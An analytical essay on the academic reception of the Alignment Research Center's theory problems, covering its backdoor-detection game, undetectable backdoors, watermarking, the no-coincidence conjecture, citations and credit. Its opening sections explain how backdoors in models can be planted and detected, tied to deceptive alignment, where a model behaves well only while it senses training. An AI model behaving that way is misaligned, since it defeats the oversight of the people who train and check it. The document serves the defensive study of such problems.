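Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, take the existence of undetectable backdoors as their starting point. If nobody can tell that a model has a backdoor, perhaps one can still notice when a particular input sets it off. They define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

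1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class.
2. Chance draws a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

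The order matters because if the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could sometimes make the two cases look identical, and no defender could do better than random guessing.

The main theorem is that a defender with unlimited computing power succeeds when ε is small compared with 1/d and fails otherwise. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Learning theorists have used this quantity for decades to work out how many examples a learner needs.

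The defender relearns the suspect function from random inputs and compares the result with the function's actual answer on the given input. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 100,000. The defender draws about 20,000 random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer on the given input. At most one batch in five contains an input on which f and f* differ, and a known learning method errs at most 1,000/20,000, or 5%, of the time on a new random input. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and raises the alarm if most predictions contradict the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, the paper's bound guarantees that the defender wins about 85% of games, or about 98% if ε is 1 in a million.

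That learning method takes exponential time. For polynomial-time defenders, Christiano and colleagues show that any class that can be learned efficiently from random examples is also efficiently defendable. They also show that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart.

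For decision trees, which check one input bit at a time, defence can be much faster than learning when the inputs are uniformly random. Consider trees with at most 1,000 leaves, and let f and f* differ on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. If both trees reached their answers on the trigger after checking at most 29 bits each, they would also differ on every input that matches the trigger on those bits. At least one in 2⁵⁸ inputs does, which is more than the one in 2⁶⁰ allowed, so at least one tree must check 30 or more bits on the trigger. A given 1,000-leaf tree checks that many bits on fewer than one in a million random inputs, so the defender can count the bits checked and raise the alarm at 30.

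ARC cares most about this last defence because it depends on how the function computed its answer. The paper is motivated by deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only while it detects signs of training. If ordinary training produced the deception, relearning the function might reproduce it. ARC is least satisfied with the link to VC dimension, which most theorists would probably find the most attractive part of the paper. The paper discusses all this only at the end, so a reader can follow every theorem without any interest in alignment.

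It also leaves open questions that a theorist could start on immediately. One is whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Another is whether the existence of one-way functions implies that some class of easily computed functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. ARC thought the second might not be too challenging.

Four arXiv searches on 6 December 2026 found three papers from outside ARC that cite this work, and none of them answers either question. A citation index might list more. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) discusses the work at most length, in a full paragraph listing five differences from its own model. For example, in ARC's game the attacker chooses the distribution and the input is random, while in the paper's model the distribution comes from nature and the attacker chooses the input. ARC's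 defender can also read the function's description, while the paper's defender can only query the model.

Goldwasser and colleagues aim to remove backdoors without detecting them. Their example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and has it add the results. If the errors in these three steps are independent, all three succeed at least 61% of the time, so the majority answer over 101 attempts is wrong only about 1% of the time. The paper, which appeared at STOC 2025, proves similar guarantees for models of certain simple functions. However, each paper describes the other as concurrent work, so this was a parallel project.

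*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a study of watermarks and adversarial defences, also compares its model with ARC's. Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) studies attackers who can tamper only with training labels. Any procedure that installs a trigger this way is also an algorithm for learning the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it. Kaneko cites ARC's negative result in a single sentence, to explain that ARC's attacker is more powerful because it chooses the function directly. The reference list in Choi and Wu's lecture notes includes *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* but not ARC's paper.

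### What separates the cases

| | Watermarks | Undetectable backdoors | Debate | ARC's backdoor game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made definitions | Indistinguishability, error-correcting codes | Indistinguishability | Debate systems, interactive proofs | Learning from examples, VC dimension |
| Known assumptions | Noisy linear equations | Digital signatures, lattice problems | None needed for PSPACE | One-way functions, obfuscation |
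| Partial results possible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use outside alignment | Identifying AI-written text | Auditing outsourced models | Less immediate | Indirect |
| First citable source | Blog post and talks | FOCS paper | 2018 preprint | 2024 preprint, then ITCS |
| Work by others | New definitions, constructions and limits | Extensions, a critique, defences | Mostly with one of the proposers | Comparisons and citations |

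All four problems had definitions, assumptions and partial results, so these do not explain the differences in uptake. They may still be necessary, since the 2022 problem of heuristic estimators has no agreed definition and partial results on the no-coincidence conjecture are hard to find. But ARC's ITCS paper shows that supplying all three does not guarantee that other researchers will take up the work. Starting with a proper paper is an even weaker predictor of uptake, since watermarking spread from a blog post.

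Of the possible explanations for which problems theorists adopted, practical use fits the record best. Teachers, publishers and AI companies all have reasons to want to know who wrote a text, and Aaronson says that Google DeepMind has deployed a watermarking scheme extremely similar to his. Google and Amazon helped to fund the work on open-source watermarks, and J.P. Morgan and Visa supported some of the researchers who wrote the paper on public detection. Clients who outsource training have just as clear a reason to care about backdoors. ARC's game has less practical use because its trigger is random, and a real attacker would usually prefer to choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger does not fit deceptive alignment well either. A related forum post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, explains that an unconstrained adversary always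 wins, but any particular constraint may be unrealistic.

Uptake also varied with who posed the problem. Aaronson and Goldwasser are prominent professors with students, lecture invitations and courses of their own. Gunn was once Aaronson's undergraduate student, and Vafa was the teaching assistant for the MIT course. ARC has visitors, but they work on its problems at ARC and don't build research groups elsewhere. Four cases are too few to tell whether this or practical use explains the uptake, especially since the two successful problems had both advantages. ARC's paper also came out more than two years after the 2022 backdoor paper and may yet gain followers.

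Aaronson, a prominent academic with a research group and a widely read blog, has promoted ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. The conjecture has no practical use, and so far his promotion has led to one paper, which he co-wrote. This is slight evidence that practical use matters more than a prominent advocate in getting academics to adopt a problem.

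## How did informal framing, motivation and venue affect credit and citations?

Aaronson's promotion led to one paper on the no-coincidence conjecture, and few outside papers cite ARC's other theoretical work. The table counts papers and theses found in arXiv searches on 6 December 2026 or in the reference lists of related papers. The searches did not use Google Scholar or Semantic Scholar, the usual sources of citation counts, so every figure is a minimum.

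| Cited work | First public | Citing works by ARC authors | By alignment researchers | By academic theorists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic estimators | November 2022 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoor game (later at ITCS 2025) | September 2024 | None found | 1 | 4 |
| Iterated expectations | October 2024 | None found | None found | None found |
| No-coincidence conjecture (blog post) | February 2025 | None found | None found | 1 |
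| Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem | 2025 | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| For comparison: the academic paper on undetectable backdoors | April 2022 | 1 | 1 | 4, without a search |

The two ARC works in the first row are Neyman's thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* and the iterated expectations paper by Christiano and colleagues. The third is the compact proofs paper by Gross and colleagues, which ARC funded.

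ARC's backdoor paper has five outside citations, though arXiv searches for it found only three. Dunbar and Aaronson cite it in half a sentence, to support the claim that someone can obfuscate a model so that its internals reveal nothing. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) objects that ARC's impossibility result assumes an attacker who deliberately hides the backdoor, and suggests that ordinary safety training might have the same effect by accident. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* calls its own definitions and ARC's "a priori incomparable". None of the five papers extends ARC's theorems.

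At least three of them discuss ARC's paper alongside *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, the academic paper in the last row. Anyone who writes about backdoors has to cover the existing literature, which now includes ARC's paper. The 2022 problem has no such literature. Neyman's thesis gives examples of heuristic arguments about Fermat's last theorem, random logical formulas and Conway's Game of Life, but notes that little earlier work tries to formalise the rules behind them. Because few people study the subject, a paper on it will have few citations however good it is.

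The backdoor paper had five outside citations and the heuristic estimators paper had one, a difference that is probably not due to luck. The backdoor paper had been public for 27 months and the heuristic estimators paper for 49. If both attracted outside citations at the same monthly rate, at least five of the six would go to the newer paper only about 2% of the time. But a proper citation index might well list one more citation of the older paper, which would raise that figure to 6%. The comparison also can't identify a cause, because the papers differ in several ways at once. The backdoor paper has exact definitions, a refereed venue and an established literature, and the older paper has none of these.

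Citation counts also rank the problems in the wrong order. Only one paper cites the no-coincidence conjecture, but that paper proves a theorem about a variant of it. De Bona's amplification argument, the only outside result about the conjecture itself, is a forum post, so it isn't counted as a citation.

### Who gets credit for the conjecture?

ARC formulated the no-coincidence conjecture in 2023, though the copy of the post on ARC's site does not give that date. The post refers to "our" conjecture throughout. The writer uses "I" mainly to introduce the contents and to explain why theorists should find the conjecture compelling. The post has no acknowledgements and does not identify who first had the idea.

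Outsiders have filled this gap in different ways. Dunbar and Aaronson call it ARC's conjecture and cite the post as Neyman (2025), after its author. In his talk that autumn, Aaronson described the conjecture as a question that Christiano, "then of" ARC, had raised a couple of years earlier. Both can be right, since Christiano could have asked the question, his colleagues could have helped make it precise, and Neyman could have written it up. Still, someone who knew only the paper would credit Neyman rather than Christiano, whom Aaronson credited in his talk.

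Gowers has lost more credit than either of them. ARC names him in the first sentence of its post, but Dunbar and Aaronson do not list his essay in their references, and Aaronson did not mention him in the talk. The abstract for Aaronson's Stony Brook lecture refers to "Paul Christiano's No-Coincidence Principle". Both the idea and the name came from Gowers, and Christiano and ARC added the computational conjecture.

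In a theory paper, the author list and acknowledgements would normally settle such questions. In their ITCS paper, Christiano and colleagues thank Dmitry Vaintrob for an earlier version of the results in an appendix, and Thomas Read for finding an example and helping with proofs. They also name five people who contributed to the wider project. Two sentences like these would have removed the uncertainty about the conjecture, and a blog post has room for them, so the confusion comes more from a habit of informal writing than from the medium.

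The informal framing and venue have probably done little harm so far. Christiano and Neyman both have jobs at ARC, and nobody disputes that the conjecture came from ARC. Attribution would matter more to the graduate students and postdocs ARC invites to visit, because they may later need to show a hiring committee which ideas were theirs.

No theorist or ARC researcher is known to have said publicly who deserves credit for the conjecture, and there is no known complaint that someone lost citations because of blogging. ARC came closest to addressing credit in its 2023 prize announcement, where it promised to make a winner a co-author if the solution became a significant part of a paper.

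### Four forms of publication

ARC has published its theoretical work as arXiv papers, blog posts, refereed conference papers and, in December 2026, a file on Google Drive.

An arXiv paper gets a DOI (a permanent identifier), a dated record of every version and links to the main citation indexes. This establishes priority to the day without refereeing. For example, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* was first posted on 14 April 2022 and revised on 9 November 2024. The revision has made citations slightly inconsistent, with Dunbar and Aaronson dating the paper to 2024 and others to 2022.

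A paper's arXiv category also affects who sees it. ARC filed its 2022 paper under artificial intelligence, so a complexity theorist who follows only the complexity listing could easily miss it. The academic backdoor paper was filed under machine learning but also listed under cryptography.

Publishing at a conference adds peer review and a permanent place in the proceedings. Dunbar and Aaronson's reference list gives an editor, a volume, page numbers and a DOI for ARC's ITCS paper, but only a web address for the no-coincidence conjecture. The bibliography database dblp lists the ITCS version and the preprint separately on Hilton's page, so anyone counting citations by hand has to combine the two.

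Such databases mostly omit blog posts. The bibliography page *Eric Neyman* lists at least 12 papers from 2018 to 2024, counting both his thesis and its arXiv copy. The page stops before the year of the no-coincidence post, but even an updated version would probably omit the post. Someone who looked up Neyman's work there would therefore miss his most discussed problem.

The post also had no referees. A referee might have corrected the footnote, still wrong on ARC's site, that confuses satisfiable with unsatisfiable formulas. More importantly, a referee would have had to assess ARC's claim that its weakening of NP = coNP is "to our knowledge" new. Readers of the forum copy did provide some review, and faster than most journals would have. Within about a month, De Bona had noticed that the 99% condition was ambiguous and had posted an argument about strengthening it. Preprints can contain errors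 too. For example, the version of the conjecture that Dunbar and Aaronson state for neural networks has inconsistent numbers.

The Google Drive file is the weakest of the four forms. It contains *Outperforming Monte Carlo in the average case using mechanistic estimators*, the paper ARC was about to release when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to one of its conjectures. Hilton and colleagues link to the file from a blog post, which gives the date and the nine authors' names. The file has no DOI or public version history, and its owner can replace or delete it at any time. A theorist who later proves one of the paper's results about random formulas, tensors or linear operators might never learn that ARC proved it first.

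Citing the counterexample is even more awkward, because the paper does not contain it and the blog post has only the AI-generated summary. Anyone citing the disproof would have to cite nine people who did not find it. ARC did not write the result up properly because the result mostly ended that line of research for them. That was sensible, but it makes the work less useful to everyone else.

### Did informal framing put theorists off?

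There is moderately good evidence that informal framing reduces uptake. Outside researchers have proved some theorems in response to ARC's precisely stated problems, but the 2022 problem has received only a mention, and the search found no outside citations of the paper that followed it.

Informal framing can also make precise questions hard to find. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* includes a conjecture that no efficient algorithm can accurately combine two partial sums over pairings. Researchers who study the complexity of counting are best equipped to settle it, but they would have little reason to open a paper with that title. ARC might have reached them by posting the conjecture separately, with a title about counting pairings.

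Stating a problem precisely is not enough to attract outside work. The formal questions in ARC's backdoor paper have no known outside answers, whereas watermarking began as an engineering idea in a lecture, and other theorists supplied many of the definitions. Informal framing probably explains why nobody has proved theorems about the 2022 problem, but not why the more precise problems attracted so little work.

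A May 2026 paper on random networks by Wu and colleagues offers a better test of whether framing matters. They present the task as a standard problem in numerical estimation and call the quantity they want to estimate a quenched average, a term from statistical physics. The motivation still comes from ARC, but physicists and machine-learning theorists will recognise the problem. If they take it up in the next few years, ARC's framing of its earlier problems will look like more of a mistake.

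### Did the alignment motive?

ARC's 2022 paper did not bring in academic theorists, even though it kept its alignment motive in the background. Because the motive is hard to find, the paper is a fairly good test of whether theorists are put off by a story about deceptive AI. The main text covers number theory, circuits and what a good estimator should do, and Christiano and colleagues leave the applications to machine learning for the appendices. Jenner (2022) told readers of an alignment forum, in a summary titled *ARC paper*, that the paper was "not explicitly about AI alignment".

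The backdoor paper also puts little emphasis on its motive. ARC explained the link to deceptive alignment mainly in a separate post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Several theorists cited the paper, but none continued the work.

The motive seems to have helped the no-coincidence conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson begin with the interpretability of AI models and argue that if the conjecture is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and probably exist inside AI models. An alignment grant paid for Aaronson's work, and De Bona came across the problem on an alignment forum. Without the motive, there might have been no outside work on the conjecture.

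The motive also leads other alignment researchers to cite the work, even blog posts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites "Christiano, 2022" for mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea of flagging a model's action when the reasons behind it are abnormal. This is almost certainly his blog post on the subject, since the heuristic estimators paper of the same year has three authors. Someone counting citations carelessly could easily credit the paper instead.

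The explanation that the motive put some theorists off cannot be ruled out, because nobody writes a paper about why they ignored a problem. But no theorist is on record as having avoided an ARC problem for this reason, and the cases that can be checked are slight evidence against it.

### Is there really no venue?

Theorists who prove results about alignment can publish them in the usual venues, and ARC has had no obvious difficulty doing so. Besides the ITCS paper, Hilton's work with Gabriel Wu on rare outputs of language models appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to his dblp page. Academic work on backdoors has appeared at FOCS and STOC, and a paper by Bogdanov and colleagues appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

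A conjecture with a motivation and few theorems is harder to publish. ITCS is the most natural venue for one, and the no-coincidence post already contains a hardness proof, an account of failed formulations and a counting argument. With De Bona's amplification argument or a theorem about a restricted class of circuits, it could have been a reasonable submission. There is no record that ARC submitted it anywhere, so the lack of a venue may be partly ARC's choice.

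The dates also suggest that venue has a limited effect on citations. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* came out in October 2024, and Goldwasser and colleagues followed in November. Both discuss ARC's backdoor paper, which was still only a preprint, so two of its four known citations from theorists did not depend on the proceedings. They required only an arXiv paper on a subject that other people were already working on. ARC could have produced an arXiv paper on the no-coincidence conjecture by reformatting a blog post.

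### Time, difficulty and ARC's own choices

Some of these problems are new. The no-coincidence conjecture had been public for 22 months by December 2026, which is about long enough for one theory paper to go from idea to conference. Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem has had even less time to collect citations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published late. According to its *Research update*, it did most of the work for the October 2024 paper in 2023, and it waited more than a year to publish the no-coincidence conjecture. Until then, only people who talked to ARC could work on either problem. But the 2022 paper has been out for four years, so newness doesn't explain its reception.

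Although difficulty is a good explanation for the lack of solutions, it doesn't explain the lack of citations well, because theorists often cite problems they can't solve. The Unique Games Conjecture, for example, became famous without a proof.

ARC's changes of direction probably matter more. When ARC published the no-coincidence conjecture, it had not worked directly on the problem for a while. Neyman wrote in 2025 that most of ARC's progress that year came from concentrating on a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. The write-up of Aaronson's talk presents the conjecture in the middle and ends with an advertisement for visiting positions at ARC, which describes the sampling work and links to a post about it. Students who followed up their interest would have been led to a different problem. ARC also stopped publishing on the conjecture, so it no longer gave others new results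 to cite and extend.

Hiring directly affects the table. Neyman first worked at ARC as an intern in 2022, while a doctoral student. His thesis would be the best example of academic uptake of the 2022 problem if he had never gone to ARC. Andrea Lincoln, the academic co-author of the iterated expectations paper, also contributed to the backdoor project. Neekon Vafa posted a paper on backdoors with Bogdanov and colleagues in July 2026, during the roughly six months ARC spent on its sampling conjecture, but his work on that conjecture appeared under ARC's name.

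Even the outside work involves some of the same people. Vaintrob, whom ARC thanks in its backdoor paper, also pointed Dunbar and Aaronson to the physics they needed for their theorem. Few people know these problems well, and ARC has worked with many of them.

Neyman, Lincoln and Vafa might never have thought about these problems without ARC, so recruiting them did not necessarily take work away from universities. If so, recruitment produced the research but also meant that it no longer counted as outside work. Vafa is the hardest case to judge, because he was already publishing theorems about AI security. Still, three theorists is a large number when only one paper from academic theory cites the no-coincidence conjecture. Of all the proposed causes, recruitment and ARC's changes of direction have the clearest evidence, and ARC controls both. The evidence is weaker for informal framing and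 weakest for the alignment motive.
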